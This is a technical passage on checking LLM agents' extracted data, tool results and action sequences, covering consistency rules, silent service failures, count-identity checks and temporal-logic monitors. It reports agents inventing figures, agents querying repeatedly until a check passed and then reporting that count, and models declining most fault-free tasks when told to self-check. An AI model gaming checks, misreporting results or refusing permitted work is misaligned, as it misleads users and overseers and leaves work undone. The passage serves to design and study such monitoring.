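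People also make errors that affect two fields at once. Scholtus (2016), in *A generalized Fellegi-Holt paradigm for automatic error localization*, notes that human editors sometimes swap a cost with the matching revenue, or move part of an amount from one field to another. In his test on 1,025 artificial records with up to three errors each, the smallest-change method failed to identify exactly which values were wrong in 24% to 32% of records, depending on how it weighted the fields. A version that could also undo swaps, transfers and wrong signs failed in 13% to 17%. Scholtus generated the errors from the same types that this version could undo, so the gain on real data may be smaller.

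Fellegi and Holt preferred to consult the original form or ask the respondent when they could. Statistical offices often lack the time and money for that, but an agent can reread an invoice in seconds. When a record breaks a rule, the harness should therefore hold it, flag the suspect fields, and get the new value from a fresh reading or a person.

### Data validation in machine learning

Machine-learning engineers faced a similar problem in the 2010s, when automated pipelines began feeding models new data every day. Zinkevich, Polyzotis and colleagues argued in *Data Validation for Machine Learning* (2019) that errors in this data can cancel out any gain in a model's accuracy. Fast Forward Labs' *Two approaches for data validation in ML production* (2019) describes a validator that infers a schema from the pipeline's existing data, compares each new batch with it, and sends any mismatch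 to a person. TensorFlow (2018), Google's machine-learning project, advised developers to fix the data when its own tool found a mismatch, or to update the schema if the data had changed for a good reason, such as a new valid category.

An inferred schema is learned from past records, so a correct record may fail it. If the company has only received invoices in euros, the schema will flag the first genuine one in dollars.

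Other tools let engineers declare the tests themselves, for example that an order number is never empty. *Deequ data quality validation for machine learning pipelines* explains that these tests are needed because data comes from many kinds of storage, many of which cannot enforce such rules or have no schema at all.

These tools test a model's input data. *Model Assertions for Monitoring and Improving ML Models* (Kang, Raghavan and colleagues, 2020) extends the idea to outputs. A model assertion is any function that takes a model's inputs and outputs and returns a score for how serious an error seems, with 0 meaning that it flags no error. One assertion in the paper checks whether a self-driving car's camera and laser scanner detect the same objects. Another flags a car that disappears from a video for one frame and then reappears.

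Each assertion that Kang and colleagues tested took at most 60 lines of code. Between 88% and 100% of the assertions' alarms were correct, but these figures do not show what share of all errors they caught. The assertions often caught errors that the model made with high confidence, which a monitor that looks for uncertain outputs would miss. When the camera and scanner disagree, at least one is wrong, but the assertion does not identify which.

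Database researchers write consistency rules as denial constraints, which generalise Fellegi and Holt's forbidden combinations to several records at once. In this notation, r and s stand for any two different invoice records:

```
not ( r.net + r.tax ≠ r.gross )
not ( r.supplier = s.supplier  and  r.invoice_number = s.invoice_number )
not ( r.supplier = s.supplier  and  r.bank_account ≠ s.bank_account )
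```

The first line is the sum rule. The second forbids recording an invoice twice, and the third forbids two bank accounts for one supplier. Only the first can be checked using a single record. For the others, the harness must look up earlier invoices. The third will also raise a false alarm when a supplier really changes banks.

Most of these methods carry over to a single output from a model, but one does not:

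| Method | Can it check one new invoice record? |
|---|---|
| Types, ranges and allowed values | Yes |
| Rules between fields | Yes |
| Comparison with a second source | Yes, if one exists |
| Uniqueness and single-value rules | Yes, with access to earlier records |
| Tests on distributions | No, they need a batch |

A distribution test checks for skew, a difference between the data a model was trained on and the data it receives in use. Google Cloud's ML.VALIDATE_DATA_SKEW function, for example, compares statistics for the data in use with the training-data statistics from when the model was created, and reports unusual differences. Such a test can't check a single invoice, because it needs many values to compare. If the model began to misread sevens as ones, the average amount might fall noticeably over a month, but by then the company would have paid the invoices.

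### Three levels of checks on receipts

Hemmer, Coustaty and colleagues (2025), in *Neurosymbolic Information Extraction from Transactional Documents*, applied consistency rules to language models that read receipts. Their checks have three levels:

1. **Syntax.** The output must fit a JSON schema with 53 fields. A field with no value on the receipt must still be present, with the value null.
2. **Presence in the source.** Every extracted value must appear, character for character, in the text that separate character-recognition software (OCR) reads from the image.
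3. **Arithmetic.** The amounts must satisfy the equations that link them, to within 0.5%.

The main equations, with the figures from the example invoice, are:

```
taxable amount = sum of the items' net amounts     1,200 + 350  = 1,550
tax            = net total × tax rate              1,550 × 0.20 = 310
gross total    = net total + tax                   1,550 + 310  = 1,860
```

The third level also requires at least one item, a net or gross total, and a tax rate between 0 and 1. Errors (b) and (e) fare differently at each level:

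| Level | (b) Gross total of 1,680 | (e) Item of 1,100, the rest recomputed |
|---|---|---|
| Syntax | Accepts | Accepts |
| Presence in the source | Rejects: 1,680 is not on the invoice | Rejects: 1,100, 1,450, 290 and 1,740 are not on the invoice |
| Arithmetic | Rejects: 1,550 + 310 is not 1,680 | Accepts |

The presence check catches error (e) because the OCR software copies figures without recalculating them. Even if a smudge made the OCR software read the item as 1,100 too, the three recomputed totals would still be missing from the OCR text. However, the check accepts a figure from anywhere on the page. If the model reports the net total, 1,550, as the gross total, the figure passes the presence check, and only the arithmetic check can reject it. An error can escape both checks if the file also contains an older invoice and the model copies all its figures from that invoice.

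Hemmer and colleagues first tested two models, with 8 and 12 billion parameters, without training them for the task. They used two public receipt datasets, CORD and SROIE, and measured accuracy with the F1 score, which combines the share of extracted values that are right with the share of expected values that the model found. Receipts that passed all three levels had an F1 score 5 to 13 points higher, on a scale of 100, than the full set. But only 12% to 44% of receipts passed, and at most 4.5% of those had every field right.

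The results for the smaller model after training on correctly labelled receipts are more useful, because it made few enough errors for the checks to separate good records from bad. Coverage and false alarms follow from the published percentages:

| Per 100 receipts | CORD | SROIE |
|---|---|---|
| Extractions with every field right | 74 | 17 |
| Rejected among these | 3 | 5 |
| Extractions with at least one error | 26 | 83 |
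| Rejected among these | 12 | 48 |
| **Coverage** | **46%** | **58%** |
| **False alarm rate** | **4%** | **31%** |

The checks missed about half of the faulty extractions. On CORD, all the rejections came from the arithmetic checks. On SROIE, the presence check caused nearly all the false alarms, probably because it rejects a correct value whenever the OCR software has misread it or split a long name. A designer could limit this check to amounts, which are short and matter most for payment.

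Hemmer and colleagues also let the 12-billion-parameter model, without the extra training, try each CORD receipt 16 times, and kept an answer that passed the rules. Receipts with an accepted answer rose from 44 to 83 in 100, but those with every field right rose only from 2 to 3. Repeated attempts gave the model more chances to satisfy the rules, but nearly all the additional accepted answers contained errors.

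### Genuine documents that break the rules

Even a perfect reader would fail these checks sometimes. In the correct labels that Hemmer and colleagues prepared, 3.5% of CORD receipts and 4.5% of SROIE receipts break at least one arithmetic rule. They list the reasons, starting with the most common:

- The program misinterprets a comma or full stop and gets the wrong number.
- The schema has no place for something on the receipt, such as a discount printed only as a percentage.
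- A figure that the equation needs is cut off or too faint to read.
- The seller added up wrongly or rounded too much.

Only the last reason is an error by the seller. At these rates, a company with 1,000 similar documents a month would have to examine 35 to 45 of them even if the model never made a mistake. Better number parsing and a more complete schema could remove some of these false alarms without weakening the rules.

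In *An error localisation problem with hard and soft edits*, Scholtus distinguishes hard rules, which every correct record must satisfy, from soft rules, which a correct record may occasionally break. If software treats a soft rule as hard, it will change correct records that break the rule. For a copied invoice, the sum rule is soft, so an invoice that breaks it should go to a person rather than be corrected automatically.

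### Nested totals

When a document has several levels of totals, the sums that fail can show where an error is. Suppose items add up to subtotals, and subtotals add up to a grand total. A wrong item breaks only the lower sum, and a wrong grand total breaks only the upper one. A wrong subtotal breaks both, and it is the only field that the two rules share. Fellegi and Holt used the same reasoning to find the age field.

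*Information Extraction From Fiscal Documents Using LLMs* (Aggarwal, Kulkarni and colleagues, 2025) used such totals to check data extracted from the budget of the Indian state of Karnataka, which fills seven volumes and more than 1,000 pages. The researchers had no correct version to compare with. Gemini 2.5 Pro read the pages, and ordinary code then ran 2,311 consistency checks, of which 1,952 (84%) passed.

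There were two kinds of checks. Sums of detailed entries matched their printed totals in 80% of cases, while totals that the budget prints in two different tables matched in 96%. An error in any one entry can make a sum fail, which may explain the lower rate. Each failure report gave a location. One pointed to a total on page 3 of the first volume, where two of the four yearly columns failed, so a person had only those two columns to reread. The 84% is not an accuracy rate, because matching figures can both be wrong and a mismatch may come from an error in the printed budget.

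### When consistency improves extraction

Rules can also link facts that are not numbers. For example, if A is married to B, then B must be married to A. *When Does Consistency Pay Off?* (Sun, 2026) tested whether such rules help models extract facts from documents, and found that the result depends partly on the reference answers used for scoring.

Sun had GPT-5.2 extract facts from 998 documents using several methods and scored the same outputs against two sets of reference answers. Against the original set, which omits many true facts, the best method had the model revise its own answer with no outside evidence, and a method that told the model which rules it had broken came fifth. Against a fuller set, the method with rule feedback came first. The self-revising model had deleted 6,942 facts, of which 14% were true according to the original set and 31% according to the fuller one, so its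 score against the original set was inflated by deletions of true facts. A company that tests its checks on badly labelled invoices could likewise choose the wrong checks.

The simplest method did best on a second set of documents, which had nearly complete reference answers. Ordinary code added every fact the rules implied, which raised the F1 score from 0.671 to 0.711. Giving the model feedback based on the rules and letting it reason reached 0.694 and cost 3.6 times as much.

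But implied facts can be wrong when the facts they come from are wrong. With the much smaller model Qwen3-8B, the same approach raised the share of satisfied rules from about 2% to 95%, while the F1 score changed by at most 0.012. Most of the added facts followed correctly from false ones, just as the totals in error (e) follow correctly from a misread item.

### Skipped rules, loose tolerances and computed fields

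A wrong record can pass because a rule never ran. Hemmer and colleagues evaluate an equation only if every field in it has a value. If the model makes error (b) and also leaves out the tax and the tax rate, the harness has nothing to compare 1,680 with, so it accepts it. A model that extracts fewer fields therefore breaks fewer rules. In Sun's main test, about 85% of GPT-5.2's basic outputs triggered no rule. Sun scored their consistency as undefined instead of perfect, because a perfect score would train models to extract less.

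The harness should therefore distinguish between "passed" and "not evaluated", and hold an invoice if an essential rule did not run. It can also make the fields compulsory. However, *From Unstructured Recall to Schema-Grounded Memory* (Petrov, Gusak and colleagues, 2026) warns that models fill gaps with plausible guesses, so the presence check needs to cover the compulsory fields too.

A tolerance can also hide errors. Hemmer and colleagues allow 0.5% for rounding, which is 9.30 on the example invoice. The rule rejects 1,680 but would accept 1,868, a misreading of a single digit. On an invoice for 400,000, the tolerance is 2,000. Rounding to the nearest cent changes each amount by at most half a cent, so the sum of 20 items and its printed total can differ by at most 10.5 cents. A tolerance based on the number of items instead of the size of the total would catch 1,868, though it would raise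 more false alarms for sellers who round more coarsely.

The last mistake is to compute a field from the others and then use it to check them. Hemmer and colleagues' software fills in missing values wherever an equation allows it. If a model extracts only the items, the software calculates the totals from them, and the record passes the check even if an item is wrong.

An equation can't check a total that was calculated from it. The example invoice has two items, three totals and three equations. If the model reads all five figures from the page, all three equations can be used as checks. Each total that the harness calculates instead uses up one equation, so if it calculates all three, there are no checks left. The harness should therefore mark every value as read or calculated, and not count an equation as a check if it was used to fill in a field.

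In error (e), the model does these calculations itself and returns 1,450, 290 and 1,740 as if it had read them. All three equations have then been used to produce the values and can no longer check them, but the harness has no record of this.

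## Checking tool results that look successful

Suppose the agent asks the company's ledger service how many invoices from one supplier are unpaid. The filter is named `status`, but the agent uses `state`, the name in its documentation. The service ignores the unrecognised filter and returns 40, the total number of invoices from that supplier, instead of 3, the number unpaid. The response still has the HTTP status code 200, which signals success.

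The reply is a whole number in a plausible range, so it passes type checks, range limits and a test for empty results. The service would send the same reply if all 40 invoices really were unpaid, so a check that sees only the reply and never rejects correct replies must accept it. The harness can detect the error only by using further queries or the service's published rules to determine what the service counted.

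This can happen even when no single part of the system is broken. The agent followed its documentation, and some services ignore unknown names by design. *Silent Failures in Agent-Tool Interaction* (2026), an audit of the ToolUniverse tool collection, therefore treats silent failure as a property of the whole chain from the agent to the service.

### How often services fail silently

Li, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *SilentProbe*, sent deliberately altered requests to commercial services from 27 vendors. Four requests to one people-search service show two kinds of silent failure:

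| Job level | Company size | People found |
|---|---|---|
| `vp` | `51,200` | 28,417 |
| `vice_president` | `51,200` | 0 |
| `vp` | `51-200` | 160,884 |
| `vp` | left out | 160,884 |

The service recognises `vp` but not `vice_president`, and it expects a comma in the range. It returns zero matches for the unknown term. It ignores the malformed range, so the last two counts are equal. Ignoring the range is the more dangerous failure because a large, plausible count arouses less suspicion than a zero.

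The probe makes this comparison automatically. It sends a basic request (C), the same request with a valid value added (A), and the same request with an altered value (B):

```
B returns an error      honest failure
B matches A             the service understood the altered value
B is empty, A is not    silent failure: unknown term, no matches
B matches C             silent failure: filter discarded
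anything else           silent failure: value reinterpreted
```

Excluding values the service understood, whether an altered request produced an error depended on where the vendor had stated the rule. All 111 requests produced an error when the rule was in a machine-readable schema, but 44 of 61 failed silently when it appeared only in the documentation text. A shared gateway in front of the vendors raised 110 of the 111 errors, so the result mainly shows that a validator can enforce only rules it can parse. Across 2,501 public service descriptions, only 15.2% of the 721,320 parameters had a machine-readable rule.

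The tests covered only cheap, read-only services available through the gateway, so the 44 of 61 figure is not an estimate for services in general. The gateway's operator is also affiliated with the researchers.

Dip and colleagues found silent faults in 11 of 15 public research services. Ten of them ignored at least one plausibly misnamed filter and returned the unfiltered count. ChEMBL, a chemistry database, returned a count of 2,921,148 instead of 4,225, about 691 times the correct number. Three services ignored a misspelt value, and six of the 14 that the researchers could test returned fewer records than requested without reporting an error. These figures show how many services can fail this way, but not how often real requests trigger the faults.

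Agents often miss errors in tool results that look successful. In *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures* (2026), six models recognised that something was wrong in 91.3% of the trials with an error message, but in only 58.8% of those with a wrong value in the expected format. Prompting the models to check every call did not remove this difference. The models also reported problems in 26.8% of trials that had none.

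An agent that notices the failure may still be unable to fix it. Li and colleagues examined 94 runs that ended with an empty result. In 11 of these, the agent tried another term but never found one that worked. Agents looking for people in information security tried terms such as "security", "cybersecurity" and "infosec", but the accepted term was `it`. In 41% of the 94 runs, the agent wrongly told the user that there were no matches, and in 12% it invented a figure.

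### Relations between queries

Chen, Cheung and Yiu (1998), in *Metamorphic Testing*, proposed a way to test programs whose output is hard to check. The tester runs the program again on a related input and checks a relation that must hold between the two outputs. For example, confirming that a route through a large road network is the shortest is hard. But if every road runs both ways, the shortest distance from x to y must be the same as from y to x.

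Another example from Chen and colleagues applies to empty results. If a search doesn't find an entry in a large database, the tester searches for an entry known to be there. An agent that finds no supplier can do the same, and if the second search is also empty, the search itself is faulty. Chen and colleagues intended the method for systems in use as well as for testing, provided that the extra runs do not modify live data, so a harness can repeat a count this way but not a payment.

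For filtered counts, the relation is:

```
N(A and B) + N(A and not B) = N(A)
```

For any conditions A and B, N(A) = N(A and B) + N(A and not B), where N is the number of records that match a condition. This holds because every record in A either satisfies B or doesn't. Suppose the ledger contains 1,000 invoices, of which 60 are unpaid. Condition A is "from this supplier", which matches 40 invoices, and B is "unpaid", which matches 3 of those 40. A query for "A and not B" should then return 37 invoices.

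| What the service does | N(A and B) | N(A and not B) | Sum | N(A) | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Applies both filters | 3 | 37 | 40 | 40 | accept |
| Ignores B | **40** | 40 | 80 | 40 | reject |
| Joins the filters with "or" | **97** | 943 | 1,040 | 40 | reject |
| Adds one to every count | **4** | 38 | 42 | 41 | reject |
| Ignores "not" | 3 | 3 | 6 | 40 | reject |
| Ignores A | **60** | 940 | 1,000 | 1,000 | accept |
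| Includes a company with a similar name | **5** | 57 | 62 | 62 | accept |

Bold figures are wrong answers to the agent's question. If the service ignores B, the identity becomes N(A) + N(A) = N(A), which is true only when N(A) is zero. In that case the right answer is also zero, so every wrong count from a service that ignores B fails the check.

If the service ignores A instead, the check misses the error, so the harness has to repeat the test with the two conditions swapped. The service then reports 60 unpaid invoices from the supplier and 60 from other suppliers, which add up to 120 instead of 60.

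If the service ignores "not", the test rejects a correct count of 3, because the fault affects only the harness's own query. If the service instead searches for names that begin with the supplier's name, it includes 22 invoices from another company. It does so in every query, so the counts are consistent whichever condition the harness tests, and the test misses the error.

Rigger and Su (2020), in *Finding Bugs in Database Systems via Query Partitioning*, used a similar relation to test database software. A condition in a database query can be true, false or unknown, because a value may be missing, so they split each query into three parts. If two of the supplier's 40 invoices have no status, the ledger may report 3 unpaid and 35 not unpaid. The two-part check then raises a false alarm because these add up to only 38. Adding the two unknown cases brings the total to 40. The method found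 175 bugs in widely used systems such as MySQL and SQLite, including 77 that produced wrong results instead of an error or a crash.

The same approach works for some other calculations. The total amount of the unpaid invoices plus the total amount of the rest must equal the total for all invoices. Averages do not add up this way, so the slides for *Finding Bugs in Database Systems via Query Partitioning* combine each part's sum and count instead.

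When a service has no way to express "not", the harness can change the filter's value and check whether the count changes. If the counts for "unpaid" and "paid" invoices are equal, the service has probably ignored the filter, though they could be equal by chance. This value-swap check caught 26 of the 28 ignored filter names in Dip and colleagues' tests.

### Evidence, permission and enforcement

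Dip and colleagues built these relations into a harness called SilentGuard. For a query with k conditions, it sends 2k extra queries to test the identity for each condition. If a test fails, it repeats the original call and checks again. If the second check also fails, it removes the count from the reply and tells the agent to query differently or answer that the count "cannot be determined". It also rejects any final answer whose count has not passed the check. After two rejections, SilentGuard returns the "cannot be determined" answer itself.

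The tests covered seven open-weight models, whose developers publish the trained parameters, using 36 counting tasks and six types of fault. Each fault occurred on every call, so repeating a call returned the same wrong number.

| After a failed check | Wrong answers under faults | Lowest and highest model | Correct answers without faults |
|---|---|---|---|
| No check | 74.0% | 32–87% | 84.9% |
| Harness warns | 70.1% | 19–87% | 86.3% |
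| Harness warns, and the model may decline | 18.2% | 0–59% | 83.5% |
| Harness withholds the count | 1.7% | 0–4% | 84.9% |

The warning contains evidence that the count is wrong, but most models reported the count anyway, often after detecting the problem. In runs with an earlier version of the warning, their average stated confidence fell from 1.00 to 0.43, and 40% of the wrong answers mentioned the warning.

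The evidence helped some models much more when they were allowed to decline, but not others. Allowing models to decline had almost no effect without evidence. With a prompt that warned about unreliable tools and allowed the model to decline, 73.3% of answers were still wrong. The earlier comparison of judges showed that blocking without evidence also does little.

When the harness enforced the check, the result depended far less on the model. Enforcement worked best when the harness also hid the failed count. In a variant that accepted only checked counts but left the failed one visible, 8.8% of answers were wrong. About half of these errors came from the agent trying other queries until one passed, then reporting that query's count.

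Three frontier models showed the same pattern:

| Wrong answers under faults | No check | Warning | Warning, may decline | Withheld |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 89.4% | 11.3% | 2.3% | 0.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 62.3% | 53.9% | 35.9% | 0.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 59.0% | 63.2% | 45.1% | 1.4% |

Sol usually heeded the warning, but its accuracy on fault-free tasks was 77.8% in that setup, compared with 98.6% with no check and 100% when the harness withheld failed counts. When the prompt told the three models to run the consistency check themselves, they gave wrong answers in only 4.5% of faulty runs. But their accuracy on fault-free tasks fell from 92.1% to 20.4%, apparently because they declined most of those tasks.

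### Misnamed filters on real services

A harness can often catch a misnamed filter without any extra counts. If the service publishes its parameter names, the harness can reject a request that uses any other name. Dip and colleagues tested this on nine public services, giving the seven open-weight models documentation in which one filter name was wrong:

| Harness | Wrong | Correct |
|---|---|---|
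| No check | 89.8% | 3.5% |
| Typed calls with a strict schema | 28.6% | 66.3% |
| Check of published names | 21.0% | 70.8% |
| Value-swap check | 17.8% | 25.7% |
| All of SilentGuard | 21.3% | 69.5% |

The name check alone did as well as all of SilentGuard. It usually led to a correct answer because the rejection listed the permitted names, so the agent could fix its request. The value-swap check left slightly fewer wrong answers, but it shows only that a filter had no effect, and the agents mostly declined to answer.

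Most of the remaining errors were on services where the filter is part of a search string, such as `human[orgn]` in the US government's NCBI gene database. The name check can't inspect the string's contents. Dip and colleagues replayed 60 wrong answers from such services and found that the count identity would have caught only eight. In 38 cases, the agent had written a different query that was internally consistent.

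A correct name with a badly formatted value also passes the name check. For example, the wildlife database iNaturalist silently ignores dates in DD/MM/YYYY format. When the documentation recommended that format, all the answers were wrong with the name check alone. With the full SilentGuard, 20.0% were wrong and 77.1% were "cannot be determined", but only 2.9% were correct.

### What withholding costs

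In the main test, SilentGuard prevented wrong answers mostly by returning "cannot be determined". In runs with faults, this made up 95.8% of its answers, and correct answers fell from 16.4% to 2.4%. Most of the lost correct answers came from the fault in which the service ignores "not", which makes the check reject correct counts. The extra queries also raised the average time for a faulty run from 9.2 to 18.9 seconds.

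The 1.7% applies only to the six fault types that the check can detect. After finishing the design, Dip and colleagues wrote six more fault types and ran the harness on them without a model. They compared withholding with automatic repair, in which the harness recalculates the count another way and releases it if the new calculation passes its own check.

| 216 tasks with unforeseen faults | Wrong | Correct | No answer |
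|---|---|---|---|
| No check | 132 (61.1%) | 84 | 0 |
| Withholding | 53 (24.5%) | 41 | 122 |
| Automatic repair | 102 (47.2%) | 79 | 35 |

Withholding answers that failed the check still left 53 wrong answers, all from faults the check could not detect, such as a search that matches word stems. Automatic repair gave more correct answers than withholding, but 49 of its repaired counts were wrong and labeled "verified". A user can't distinguish these from the correct repairs.

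Whether withholding or repair is better depends on how harmful a wrong answer is. If a correct answer scores 1 and a wrong one scores −λ, withholding scores 41 − 53λ and repair scores 79 − 102λ, so withholding is better when λ is above 38/49, or about 0.8. On the original six fault types, where repair gave 57.3% correct answers and 3.0% wrong ones, withholding is better only when λ is above about 44. Repair is therefore attractive if the designer has foreseen the faults, but a designer usually can't know in advance whether they have.

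The identity also assumes that the data doesn't change between queries. If a new invoice arrives after the first count, the sum may be off by one. Repeating the check removes many of these false alarms. The identity held in all 25 live queries on public services, though that is a small sample. Errors are harder to detect when a service gives wrong but consistent answers to every query. Dip and colleagues built such a service to defeat the check, and the check caught only 2.8% of the wrong counts.

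Checking relations between queries cannot reveal that the agent sent the wrong query. In one of Li and colleagues' tests, the documentation for a car search gave the condition as "used or new". When asked for certified pre-owned cars, the models requested `used` in all 23 attempts. The service answered that request correctly, but the request was broader than the user's. Similarly, an invoice agent could request `unpaid` invoices when the user wants disputed ones.

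### Checks learned from past results

Some tool results cannot be checked against an exact relation. A supplier's address, for example, may contain no figures to add up. In such cases, the harness can instead learn what correct results usually look like.

*The Daikon system for dynamic detection of likely invariants* (Ernst, Perkins and colleagues, 2007) describes the best-known program for this. Daikon runs a program, records the values, and reports properties that held every time, such as that a number is never zero or that one value is always a fixed multiple of another. These are only likely invariants because a later run may break them. In one example, Daikon reported that a data structure never contained an empty element. The program did not require this, but the tests had never tried to store one.

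Daikon omits patterns that could easily have arisen by chance, but it can still infer a rule that doesn't hold in general if the examples all come from the same narrow set of cases. If every past invoice was taxed at 20%, Daikon would infer that the gross total is 1.2 times the net total. This rule would catch error (b), because 1.2 × 1,550 is 1,860, not 1,680, but it would also reject the first correct invoice with a reduced tax rate.

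*AGORA* (2023), by Alonso, Segura and Ruiz-Cortés, extended Daikon to web services. On 11 operations from seven commercial services, 81.2% of the rules it learned were valid, and the resulting tests caught about six in ten deliberately inserted errors. For a later version, AGORA+, the corresponding figures were 80% and 48% on a larger set of services, according to the abstract reproduced on ecosyste.ms. Learning from examples also misses some valid rules. *SATORI: Static Test Oracle Generation for REST APIs* derives rules without running the service. Combined with AGORA+, it found 90% of the known rules in its test set.

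In *Outcome Monitors*, Panthi and Abdelfattah (2026) check a running agent's tool results against rules that their program learns from correct results, for instance that a price is always positive or that the reply repeats the requested identifier. When a result breaks a rule, the harness leaves the result in place and adds a warning, which the agent can ignore, listing other tools it could use.

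They tested this on ToolMaze, a benchmark of multi-step tasks with injected faults. The checks flagged 79.6% of the silent faults and wrongly flagged 1.39% of the correct results. Across four models, the share of completed tasks rose from 10.9% to 28.1%. The list of alternative tools seems to have caused the gain, because a warning without it had no measurable effect. Dip and colleagues also found that adding such a list to their warning reduced wrong answers from 70.1% to 37.2%.

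The learned checks were much less useful for wrong counts. In Dip and colleagues' tests, they flagged only 3.5% of faulty runs, a lower rate than the 6.2% of fault-free runs they flagged. A wrong count is usually still a positive whole number, so it breaks no pattern. Panthi and Abdelfattah found a similar limit with faults based on Wu's record of real incidents. The checks caught 25 of 30 errors in structured values but only 6 of 27 inside plausible text.

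SilentGuard withholds a result that fails an exact check but only warns about one that fails a learned check. If a rule held in n correct examples, SilentGuard estimates its false alarm rate as 1/(n + 2). Panthi and Abdelfattah's program accepts the rule "always positive" after three examples, which gives an estimate of 20%. SilentGuard withholds results only if the estimate is 1% or less, which takes at least 98 examples. The best-supported rule on ToolMaze had 52 examples, so SilentGuard never withheld a result there.

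The formula is cautious, since all the learned rules together flagged only 1.39% of correct results in Panthi and Abdelfattah's audit. In a direct comparison on 80 tasks, agents succeeded 33.5% of the time when warned about a flagged result and 32.1% when the result was withheld, a difference too small to show which is better. The stronger reason to warn is that the agent still has the data if the alarm is false. For example, an agent warned about an unusual invoice total can look up the tax rate, but it can do little if the total is withheld.

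Warnings can still do harm. False warnings appeared in 14 of 114 pairs of fault-free ToolMaze runs. Five tasks succeeded only with the monitor and five only without it, so the success rate did not change.

Retrying every call is simpler than either kind of check, and it works well if the fault disappears. On ToolMaze faults that affected only the first call, sending every call twice led to 60.4% success, compared with 47.6% for SilentGuard. But sending every call twice also repeated bookings, payments or messages 2.36 times per run on average, compared with 0.24 for SilentGuard.

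## Monitoring sequences of actions

An agent can make the right calls in the wrong order or the wrong number of times, such as paying an invoice before anyone has approved it or paying it twice. Kang, Yu and Hwang proved that a gate that receives only the pending call can't reliably detect such errors. *Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts* (Xiao, Liu and Nuzzo, 2026) describes four short runs built to contain them. In one, the agent issued a refund without first checking the policy. In another, it made three transfers where the rule allowed two. A check on single calls missed all four errors, while a check on the whole sequence caught them and accepted the correct versions of the runs.

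A trace is the recorded sequence of an agent's calls and their results. A monitor is a program that reads a trace step by step and reports any violation of a stated property. The gate against error (c) looked up the invoice's status, which some program had to keep up to date, whereas a monitor derives such a status from the calls in the trace.

### Rules about order and number

Temporal logic adds operators for time to ordinary logic. Pnueli applied it to programs in 1977, and De Giacomo and Vardi adapted it in 2013 to traces that end. Three operators cover most rules for agents. The examples refer to a run with the calls read, approve and pay:

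| Operator | Meaning | True of the example |
|---|---|---|
| always p | p holds at every step | always not refund |
| eventually p | p holds at some step before the trace ends | eventually pay |
| p until q | q holds at some step, and p at every step before it | not pay until approve |

The rule "pay an invoice only after approval, and at most once" takes two formulas:

```
(not pay until approve)  or  (always not pay)
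always (number of pay calls so far ≤ 1)
```

The first formula needs its second half because "until" requires the approval to happen eventually. Without that half, a run in which a manager rejected an invoice and the agent paid nothing would break the rule.

### Building the monitor

A standard construction turns such formulas into a finite automaton, a table that gives the next state for each state and event. The count matters here only up to one, so it fits into the states as well:

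| State | After "approve" | After "pay" | After any other call |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unapproved | Approved | **Violated** | Unapproved |
| Approved | Approved | Paid | Approved |
| Paid | Paid | **Violated** | Paid |
| Violated | Violated | Violated | Violated |

The monitor starts in the first state and looks up one cell per call:

| Step | Correct run | State | Error (c) | State |
|---|---|---|---|---|
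| 1 | find_supplier | Unapproved | find_supplier | Unapproved |
| 2 | approve | Approved | approve | Approved |
| 3 | pay | Paid | pay | Paid |
| 4 | archive | Paid | pay | **Violated** |

If the harness checks the table before it runs each call, it can block the second payment and leave the state at "Paid". The state changes before the bank replies, as the gate's "pending" status does, so if the bank turned down the first payment, the monitor will also block a legitimate second attempt. The designer can prevent this false alarm by adding a "payment refused" event that returns the state to "Approved".

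The harness needs a separate state for every invoice. With a single state for the whole run, approving one invoice would permit the payment of another, and paying a second invoice would look like a double payment. First-order temporal logic expresses this by starting the rule with "for every invoice i". The harness must also save the states between runs, because a second payment of the same invoice the next morning would appear in a new trace.

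Xiao and colleagues avoid building the full table by keeping only the part of the formula that still has to be checked and rewriting it after each call. Once the agent calls "approve", for instance, the first formula is satisfied and drops out. The work per call therefore doesn't grow with the length of the trace, although their program can report a violation some steps late.

### Safety, liveness and deadlines

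A safety property is one whose violation always shows at a definite step, after which nothing can repair the trace. The payment rule is a safety property, because no later call undoes a second payment. A liveness property requires something to happen eventually, such as "every order is eventually confirmed":

```
always (if order, then eventually confirm)
```

An unfinished trace can't refute this rule, since the next call might be the missing confirmation. A monitor therefore needs more verdicts than "satisfied" and "violated":

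| Trace so far | Payment rule | Confirmation rule |
|---|---|---|
| order | satisfied so far | unsatisfied so far |
| order, confirm | satisfied so far | satisfied so far |
| order, confirm, pay | violated for good | satisfied so far |

A fourth verdict, "satisfied for good", applies to a rule such as "eventually approve" once the approval has come. When the session ends, every verdict becomes final. ContrAgent, Xiao and colleagues' system, then lists the unfinished obligations and prompts the agent to carry them out. If the agent doesn't, the rule counts as violated.

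Schneider concluded in *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000) that a monitor that can only watch a program and halt it can enforce only safety properties. Such a monitor has to decide from the trace so far. If it halts a run that could still satisfy the policy, it will also halt correct runs that begin the same way. With a liveness property, every unfinished run could still satisfy the policy, so the monitor never has grounds to halt. Halting the agent also would not make it complete a required action, such as confirming an order.

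A deadline turns the liveness rule into a safety rule. If the agent must confirm every order within three calls, it breaks the rule on the third call if none of the three is a confirmation. ContrAgent supports the strictest version, in which the confirmation must be the next call. After an order, the harness specifies which tool the agent must use and rejects any other. A deadline in hours also needs a timer, because the time can run out while the agent makes no calls. In either case, halting at the deadline leaves the order unconfirmed but makes the failure visible.

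### Three systems for agents

Besides halting an agent, a harness can request human input, substitute another call or have the model try again. Three systems combine these responses with different rule languages. *AgentSpec* (Wang, Poskitt and Sun, 2025) reacts to single events. Agent-C, presented in *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* (Kamath, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), constrains the model while it writes a call. ContrAgent uses temporal logic directly.

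| | AgentSpec | Agent-C | ContrAgent |
|---|---|---|---|
| A rule consists of | An event, conditions and a response | Required or forbidden orders of calls, with conditions on their values | An assumption and a guarantee in temporal logic |
| Point of intervention | Before a call, after a result, at the end | During generation of a call, at the end | Before a call, before the agent receives a result, at the end |
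| Response to a violation | Stop, ask the user, run a set action or have the model reconsider | Generate another call | Block, redirect or pass to a person |
| Main tests | Risky code, household robots, driving | Customer service | Customer service, planted instructions, recorded runs |

An AgentSpec rule for the invoice agent could look like this:

```
rule @new_supplier
trigger  pay_invoice
check    !has_been_paid_before
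enforce  user_inspection
end
```

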